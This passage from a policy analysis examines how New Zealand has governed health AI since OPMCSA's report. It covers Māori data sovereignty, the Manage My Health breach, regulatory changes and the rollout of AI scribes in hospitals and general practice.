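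Recommendation 18 calls for transparent protocols for access that take Māori data sovereignty into account, with guidelines for testing tools on national data sets. This is one of the more useful proposals in the report, because a published process would let developers know whom to ask for access and let iwi know who was requesting it.

There was also a strong view in the consultation that the health sector should not adopt AI unless it was clear that outcomes for Māori would improve. That is a stricter test than principle 9, which compares a tool with the care people are likely to get. Suppose a tool speeds up diagnosis in city hospitals but does nothing for Māori in rural districts. It would pass principle 9, because city patients are better off and nobody is worse off, but it would fail the stricter test.

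The stricter test makes sense because a tool that helps the average patient can still widen health inequalities. Researchers who study these inequalities find that better-off people usually benefit first from medical advances, and OPMCSA saw AI tools reaching private clinics before public ones.

However, using the test to bar all AI could harm the people it is meant to help. Māori tend to get worse care now, so they may have the most to lose from delaying a tool that works. It is also hard to show that a tool improves outcomes for Māori before any Māori patients have used it. The test makes more sense when applied to one tool at a time. A hospital could try a tool on a small scale with Māori patients and partners, measure the results, and expand its use only if those patients do better. Principle 4 is similar, but it does not make evidence of benefit a condition of use.

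### Foreign cloud models

Under Principle 13, New Zealand should explore ways to reduce bias and secure data sovereignty, particularly for Māori. One option is to develop generative AI in New Zealand, for use alone or alongside commercial models from overseas. The principle's last sentence is much firmer, forbidding anyone to collect, define, store or process the health data of people in New Zealand outside systems "subject to New Zealand law".

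How the principle affects foreign cloud models depends on how agencies read "subject to New Zealand law". On a strict reading, a doctor could not paste a patient's notes into a chatbot that runs on servers in the United States. On a looser reading, the doctor might be able to, because the Privacy Act 2020 also covers overseas companies that do business in New Zealand. The looser reading would allow most large AI companies and leave the data within reach of foreign courts, since the principle doesn't exclude other countries' laws. Even storing the data in Auckland may not prevent foreign access if an American company owns the data centre, because US law can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

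The rule about defining data could also cause trouble. It presumably covers the categories in a data set, such as those for ethnicity, and imported software usually comes with its categories already set.

Under a strict rule, hospitals restricted to locally hosted models would have fewer to choose from, and some patients might get a less accurate tool as a result. OPMCSA lists limited computing capacity as a barrier, and Recommendation 17 is for agencies to work out what computing the country needs to store data and host models onshore. Control over the data may be worth these drawbacks, but nobody had estimated how large they would be.

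### Equity and bias

Under Principle 7, developers and hospitals should use AI to reduce health inequities by putting the needs of disadvantaged groups first. The Ministry of Health's priority groups are Māori, Pacific people, disabled people, rural people and women. Principle 8 requires continuing audits of all AI use for bias.

Recommendation 13 adds measures specific to New Zealand. Evaluators might check how well a tool works for each group and how heavily the disease it targets affects each group. The second check matters because a tool can be equally accurate for everyone and still do little for equity if the disease is rare among the people with the worst health. The recommendation requires an equity and bias assessment before launch only in the public system, although private clinics were getting the technology first.

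OPMCSA's best example of AI helping with equity is an American study of knee X-rays. Underserved groups in the United States report more knee pain than others, even when their X-rays show the same severity of arthritis. Doctors were grading the X-rays against criteria developed decades earlier in white British populations, and many people attributed the extra pain to something outside the knee. An AI model that researchers trained on a diverse group of patients found features in the X-rays that explained more of the difference in pain than the standard grades did.

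The study is good evidence that the old criteria missed something real. It does not show that AI reduced the disparity, because nobody's treatment changed. Showing that would require doctors to use the new measure when deciding who gets treatment, and someone to check whether the gap in pain then narrowed.

Poor data could stop such a tool from working in New Zealand. One study estimated that health and disability data undercounted Māori by about 16%. An auditor cannot reliably find bias against Māori patients if the records list many of them under another ethnicity. The Covid-19 triage tool had a related problem. Its developers used data that included hospital visits, which under-represented people who struggle to reach health services. Because the care teams knew what the data lacked, they could compensate by giving priority to several groups, including Māori and Pacific patients and people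 not enrolled with a GP.

Better data would help, but collecting it means asking people to share more. OPMCSA points out that communities must feel comfortable contributing data for tools to work well for them, and that a small community may have too few patients with a rare condition to train a model. This creates a conflict between principles 1 and 4. If Māori use their authority over data to withhold it, the resulting tools may serve Māori patients badly. If the government takes the data anyway, it overrides that authority and gives people more reason to distrust it. Earning consent avoids this conflict, but it takes time, and a single serious breach can undo it.

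### Public trust and the Manage My Health breach

In 2022, researchers sent a survey on the use of health data to 9,215 people on the New Zealand Health Survey's mailing list, and 2,575 (28%) completed it. OPMCSA reports that a majority appeared comfortable with the use of their personal health data. Some were uncomfortable because they mistrusted the health system or its services, and some wanted to give specific consent. People who mistrust health services were probably less likely to respond, so the survey may overstate how comfortable the public was.

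In December 2025, hackers stole health documents from Manage My Health, a privately owned online patient portal. The breach affected 99,416 people, according to *The OPC's Phase 1 Inquiry*, a note by the law firm Buddle Findlay. Rebecca McBeth, editor of the trade publication eHealthNews, writes that the hackers put the data up for sale. The breach tested arrangements for consent and control that health AI would also rely on, although the portal was not an AI tool.

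About 91% of the people affected appear to have been in Northland, where the former district health board had a unique agreement to make some hospital records available through the portal. Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster announced an inquiry on 21 January 2026, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Executive summary of Manage My Health phase one report* (2026). In May he found that both the company and Health New Zealand had failed to keep the information secure enough.

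Webster's final report, released on 30 October, dealt with how the records got onto the portal. News Wire's *Manage My Health breached privacy rules, final report finds* (2026) describes an automated match that imported hospital documents for patients who had no account there. Health New Zealand had not asked for this. The company had no contact details for about 47,000 of the people affected, and Webster concluded that at least that many had probably not known about their accounts. Health New Zealand managed to notify 19,497 of them.

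A dynamic consent platform would not have helped those patients, because they could not change their preferences in an account they didn't know existed. Webster warned in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies* (2026) that people who never finish registering have not authorised any further collection or storage of information in their account. The legal requirement in principle 13 would not have helped either, because New Zealand privacy law already applied to both organisations.

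The case gives some support to the argument for collective rights. Webster found "a disproportionate impact on Māori patients, whānau and health services" in Northland, but the rules he found had been broken protect individuals. Iwi representatives with a say in the project might have asked why the portal held records for people who could not see them. They could not have found the security flaws without technical help, which is one reason to train more Māori data specialists, as recommendation 16 proposes.

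The inquiry also covered vendors, the subject on which the 17 principles are weakest. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner warned agencies not to rely too heavily on a vendor's own account of its security and said some independent assessment was essential. McBeth reported that Webster recommended changing the Privacy Act to make outside providers liable for security failures even when they hold data for another agency. That change would also cover many companies that store or process patient data for AI tools.

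On 27 May, Health New Zealand cancelled its contract to supply hospital information through the portal and temporarily went back to paper for most of it. Some patients elsewhere now ask their GPs for paper copies too. In July the agency proposed a new digital service that would not depend on one vendor and would start in Northland. According to News Wire, Webster wants direct engagement with the Northland community and its health providers to be central to that work.

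## How AI was to be governed, and what health agencies did

OPMCSA did not recommend a new regulator for medical AI, because in October 2023 New Zealand seemed about to get one. Under the Therapeutic Products Act 2023, due to take effect in September 2026, software with a therapeutic purpose would count as a medical device, and suppliers might need a regulator's authorisation before offering it. OPMCSA warned that the law's effectiveness would depend on authorisation criteria that nobody had yet written. Six of the 22 recommendations refer to the Act or its regulator, for tasks such as surveying clinical needs and setting product standards.

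### Rules by level of risk

OPMCSA leaned towards regulating AI by how risky each use is, an approach the European Union and IBM had also backed. A language model would then face lighter rules when drafting appointment reminders than when recommending a drug dose. Under recommendation 2, agencies would review how existing law affects AI in healthcare. They would also develop a framework, possibly with the Ministry of Health leading the work, that sorts AI tools by type and output and requires independent testing.

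Recommendation 2 also contains a rule that applies regardless of risk. Like recommendation 8, it would restrict tools that have no established method of evaluation. That is sensible for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but taken literally, it would also restrict the tool that drafts reminders. This is hard to reconcile with OPMCSA's warning that failing to innovate carries risks too.

### The advisory group and the research plans

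Until the Act took effect, the main check within the public system was the Expert Advisory Group, which already existed when the panel was writing. Its members have expertise in AI, ethics, clinical work, Māori health, privacy and law, among other fields. They judge proposals against criteria annexed to the report. OPMCSA reprints a checklist that Whittaker, the group's chair, published with colleagues in 2023, and suggests it as a starting point for other governance bodies.

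The checklist has eight domains, with different questions for new ideas, access to data and the use of existing models. A hospital that wants to buy a finished tool should ask whether it has performed as expected elsewhere, how to validate it on data from New Zealanders, and how to evaluate its impact. It should also ask whether the people who bear the risks are also the ones likely to benefit.

These are good questions, but they set no standard for an acceptable answer, so the result depends on who is answering. The group's remit also covered only Health New Zealand, so a GP or private clinic could adopt a tool without consulting the group. In 2023 Health New Zealand was still developing a checklist for reviewing tools after launch.

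Besides the surveys in recommendations 1, 3, 4 and 5, OPMCSA proposed measuring the share of locally made AI tools that New Zealand's health system uses, compared with the share that companies aim only at overseas markets (recommendation 9). It also wanted funding for research (19), advice for start-ups (21), and forums, an annual expo and help for small companies with regulatory costs (22). Its most ambitious proposal was a Centre of Research Excellence for AI in healthcare (20), which would work in partnership with the health system, partly to ensure guardianship of patient data.

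### The April 2024 workshop

The clearest consequence of the report was a workshop that OPMCSA held on 11 April 2024, with the ministry's support, to present the report and identify next steps. Town chaired it, and participants from the ministry wrote the summary, OPMCSA's *AI in Healthcare Workshop* (2024).

The participants were blunter than the report, calling the governance of healthcare "poorly equipped" to manage AI with respect to the Treaty, equity, data and monitoring. They wanted governance to extend beyond the public system, because government organisations did not regulate private healthcare, primary care or medical devices. They also noted that New Zealand regulated medicines as products but relied on individual practitioners to take responsibility for medical technology. This reliance strengthens the objection that principle 17 leaves too much liability with clinicians.

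The group discussing regulation asked whether the public sector was "being too risk-averse". Public health organisations had been told not to use a wide range of AI tools, even for some back-office work, because it was unclear whether people's data would be secure. Parts of the sector outside the public hospitals were already using Nabla Copilot, an AI scribe, extensively. Participants asked why the appetite for risk differed so much, but the summary records no answer. One likely reason is that Health New Zealand is responsible for every public hospital, whereas a GP who tries a scribe is responsible only for their own practice.

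The workshop settled on three actions:

- The agencies' existing joint work on AI should include a regulatory framework.
- Health New Zealand and the ministry should run a shared programme, building at first on the advisory group and existing work on precision health.
- Officials should talk to universities about a centre of excellence in the form of a virtual network.

A virtual network is smaller than the centre in recommendation 20. Participants liked the idea of a network because it would be relatively quick and cheap.

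### Responses from the professions and industry

In his column two weeks later, Town, who had co-authored the report and so was not an independent judge of it, wrote that he expected AI to make the health system more efficient and help break down language and cultural barriers. He expected these benefits only if patients understood AI's role in their care and audit was transparent.

McBeth's *Policies regulating use of AI in health needed* (2024) includes responses from outside the project. Karl Cole, a GP in Papatoetoe who used Nabla Copilot, said AI seemed to be in a "regulatory black hole", where users might presume somebody had tested a tool thoroughly when nobody had. He added that independent practices carried the liability but found it very hard to assess each product themselves. About 400 GPs and other independent health professionals were already testing generative AI for consultation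 notes.

Carey Campbell of the College of Nurses Aotearoa wanted nurses involved from the start in developing AI tools and deciding policy. She hoped this would prevent protests like those at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare provider whose nurses objected to untested AI. She also told nurses that colleagues who used AI well might take the jobs of those who ignored it. Cushla Smyth, chief executive of the industry body MTANZ, did not know whether the government's planned replacement for the Therapeutic Products Act would cover software.

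None of the three disputed a particular principle or recommendation. According to OPMCSA, the National Business Review cited the report on AI's potential benefits. There is little independent criticism of the report itself, so its arguments have had little public testing.

### Repeal of the Therapeutic Products Act

By the time of the workshop, the new government was already planning to repeal the Therapeutic Products Act 2023, which the report relied on. The repeal was an election promise, as the law firm Dentons explains in *New bill to repeal Therapeutic Products Act 2023 introduced*. Parliament repealed the Act in 2024. Casey Costello, the associate health minister, argued that the Act would have overregulated low-risk products and imposed unnecessary costs, according to Inside Government's *First reading for new therapeutic goods Act*.

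The Medicines Act 1981 therefore stayed in force. Under it, medical devices do not need approval before sale. Suppliers only have to enter them in a database. In February 2026, nearly two years after Cole's remark about a black hole, the ministry told its minister that this made New Zealand an international outlier. Its briefing, *Regulatory settings for medical devices* (2026), adds that medical software did not have to meet even basic standards for quality, privacy or cybersecurity. Health New Zealand, the medicines-buying agency Pharmac and the accident insurer ACC were each checking devices for themselves.

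The government's replacement is the Medical Products Bill. In its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the ministry preferred to require authorisation for all medical software, including AI with a therapeutic purpose. Suppliers of low-risk software would only need to declare that it met the standards. Higher-risk devices would generally rely on approval from a recognised overseas regulator, and the ministry expected only about 1% of new devices to need further review.

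Relying on overseas approval makes sense for a small country with few specialist assessors. But overseas approval doesn't show that a tool works well for Māori or Pacific patients, which is why OPMCSA wanted an equity and bias assessment before launch. Hospitals would still have to do that assessment themselves.

The bill takes the same risk-based approach as the report, though probably not because of it. The Ministry of Health justified its proposals by citing overseas practice and previous Cabinet decisions, and its briefing does not mention the report.

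The new law will also take effect at least three years later than the old one would have. Tim Vines, a manager at the ministry, told an industry conference in June 2026 that the bill should reach Parliament in early 2027 and could pass by the end of that year, followed by a two-year transition (McBeth, *New law regulating AI and SaMD in force late 2029 at earliest*, 2026). The report's five-year recommendations run only to late 2028, so that whole period will probably pass without the regulator they assumed.

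Even that timetable depends on who governs. Luxon's coalition fell short of a majority in the final count of the 2026 election and needed support from the centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

In a May 2026 speech covered by McBeth's *Medical Products Bill to introduce risk-based framework for software and AI regulation* (2026), Costello confirmed that AI scribes will remain outside the law. Vines distinguished scribes from software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment, which the law would probably cover. However, a routine update could add that function to a scribe. The distinction also overlooks the danger of errors in clinical notes, where a wrong dose can hurt a patient as badly as a wrong suggestion.

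### The end of the Māori Health Authority

Nine of the 22 recommendations mention the Māori Health Authority, mostly as one of the agencies that could do or oversee the work. Parliament passed the bill abolishing it on 28 February 2024, less than eleven weeks after the report came out, and the authority closed on 30 June, according to the Ministry of Health. Abolition was part of the coalition's plan for its first 100 days, so it was not a reaction to the report, but the report had assumed the authority would continue to exist.

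The explanatory note to the *Pae Ora (Disestablishment of Māori Health Authority) Amendment Bill* states that most of the authority's functions and the vast majority of its staff would move to other agencies, mainly Health New Zealand. The tasks in the report could move with them. But the bill removed the provisions for joint decision-making, and a team inside Health New Zealand is less independent than a separate agency with a formal role in decisions. That makes principle 2, which calls for Māori decision-making and governance in every AI system, harder to carry out.

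The workshop took place in the authority's last three months. Its governance group argued that addressing opportunities for Māori would improve equity and could also benefit other groups, but none of the three agreed actions names a Māori organisation.

### Health New Zealand's rules on generative AI

In September 2023, before OPMCSA had delivered its report, Health New Zealand told staff not to use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT for clinical decisions, patient documentation or personalised advice. It also used posters and a screensaver to describe data as a taonga and urge staff "don't feed it to AI", as reported in McBeth's *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health* (2023). Chris Paton of Otago University agreed with the caution because a chatbot's overconfident answers could make users less careful. He pointed out that hospitals around the world were already safely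 using narrower AI, such as software that reads radiology images.

The rules have since loosened, mainly for note-taking. The table compares Health New Zealand's early advice with its page *Generative AI and Large Language Models* as it stood in March 2026.

| Use by staff | 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering patient information | Banned in all generative AI tools | Banned in unapproved tools |
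| Drafting patient notes | Banned | Allowed with endorsed scribes |
| Clinical decisions and personalised advice | Banned | Still banned |

The newer page is itself a little out of date. It still lists Bard, a name that Google dropped in early 2024.

Health New Zealand began by building its own AI scribe. In *Use of AI-created Clinical Documentation*, a briefing for Health Minister Simeon Brown, Herries (2025) explains that the advisory group saw demonstrations of commercial scribes in October 2023. The agency started work on its own version, Tuhi, with a local developer in January 2024. It wanted control over patient data and a tool that could handle New Zealand accents and everyday Māori words. By February 2025, 52 clinicians had used Tuhi to create 403 notes, an average of about eight each, which is too few to show much about safety.

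Herries also mentions research in which clinicians failed to correct a scribe's mistakes, which is the weak point of principle 10. Tuhi at least keeps the audio, so someone can check a disputed note against what the patient said.

Brown wanted commercial scribes endorsed as well. Whittaker and Lara Hopley, the agency's chief clinical informatics officer, replied in April 2025 with *Ambient Scribes* (2025). They described a review process, warned about leaks of patient data and dependence on vendors, and said vendors must not train models on local clinical data without a formal agreement. In July the agency endorsed Heidi and iMedX after privacy and security reviews and a check against the advisory group's checklist, according to McBeth's *Two AI medical scribes endorsed by Health NZ* (2025). Only the paid enterprise versions qualified. By March 2026 the list also included T-Pro and IntelliTek,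 although Health New Zealand still had checks to complete on every product except Heidi.

This is roughly how OPMCSA thought adoption should work, with a review before a rollout. The advisory group and the published checklist predated the report, though, and the pressure to act came from clinicians and the minister. The report may have given the group more standing, but there is no sign that it started the process.

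The rollout was fast. Ten clinicians in the Hawke's Bay emergency department tried Heidi, an AI scribe, for two months and saw on average one extra patient per shift. In October 2025 Brown announced 1,000 licences for emergency departments and a programme, HealthX, to find more uses for AI, according to McBeth's *AI scribe rolled out to EDs nationwide* (2025). By March 2026 every emergency department had access. At Middlemore Hospital in Auckland, 80% of surveyed staff said the scribe improved productivity or efficiency.

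These figures are encouraging, but they come from a small pilot and a staff survey, and they measure speed and morale. Neither announcement included an error rate, although principle 5 calls for evaluating accuracy and safety as well as efficacy. In RNZ's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* (2026), Sylvia Boys, vice-president of the senior doctors' union, described how errors could arise. The scribe could misinterpret what a doctor said during an examination, and it struggled to separate patients when colleagues interrupted to discuss someone else. Old computer systems also made it hard to move the notes into discharge summaries. Boys still thought the tool was becoming useful.

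Staff without an approved AI scribe sometimes used free chatbots. In March 2026 a manager in the Rotorua Lakes district threatened mental health and addiction staff with disciplinary action for using them to write clinical notes. In Scoop's *Threats Won’t Fix Health NZ’s AI Problem, Investment Will*, Fleur Fitzsimons of the Public Service Association, a union, blamed workloads. Pasting a patient's history into a free chatbot is a serious privacy risk, but a ban does not reduce the paperwork that led staff to do it.

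The rules also cause problems where public and independent care overlap. The New Zealand College of Midwives' *AI in midwifery practice* (2025) warns that hospital staff may not rely on clinical records from unapproved AI systems. A midwife who works outside the hospital and uses an unapproved AI scribe could therefore bring notes that hospital staff are not supposed to rely on.

The report's most visible influence on professional rules is a definition of AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) defines AI as technologies that simulate human intelligence and use data to "learn, reason, self-correct and create new content". The wording is almost identical to OPMCSA's, so the council probably borrowed it.

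### General practice in 2026

Hospitals have narrowed the gap that puzzled the workshop, but general practice is still ahead. ProCare, the country's largest primary health organisation, surveyed nearly 80 of its practices in 2026, and 95% said that at least some staff used AI in their work. Green (2026), in *Survey finds GP practices embracing AI amid safety, privacy concerns*, reports that only about 1% neither used it nor were considering it. The 95% figure shows how widely AI has spread but not how heavily practices use it, because a practice counts even if only one doctor uses it. Practices with no interest in AI may also have been less likely to reply.

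More than 40 respondents used free versions of clinical scribes such as Heidi and Nabla, slightly more than used paid ones. Health New Zealand refuses to endorse free versions for its own staff because they lack the contractual and security protections of paid versions. ProCare also strongly recommends paid versions, but more than 20% of respondents named cost as a concern. Over 50 named privacy and security, which is unsurprising in the year after the Manage My Health breach, and clinical accuracy was the next most common concern. Green also reports that ProCare was training its members in security and working on ways to help them question vendors. That would partly address Cole's complaint that practices had to assess each tool on their own.

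Some providers now use AI for more than writing notes. In July 2026 Tāmaki Health, one of the country's largest private healthcare providers, put an AI Health Coach into routine care at selected clinics. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tāmaki Health launches AI coach for primary care patients* that patients can start a coaching conversation at any hour, and that the software can refer them to a human coach or a clinical team. Health New Zealand's staff may not use generative AI to give patients personalised advice, but that rule does not apply to private providers. If the coach suggests treatments, it would probably need authorisation under the Medical Products Bill. Until that law takes effect, Tāmaki Health can run the coach without any regulator's approval.
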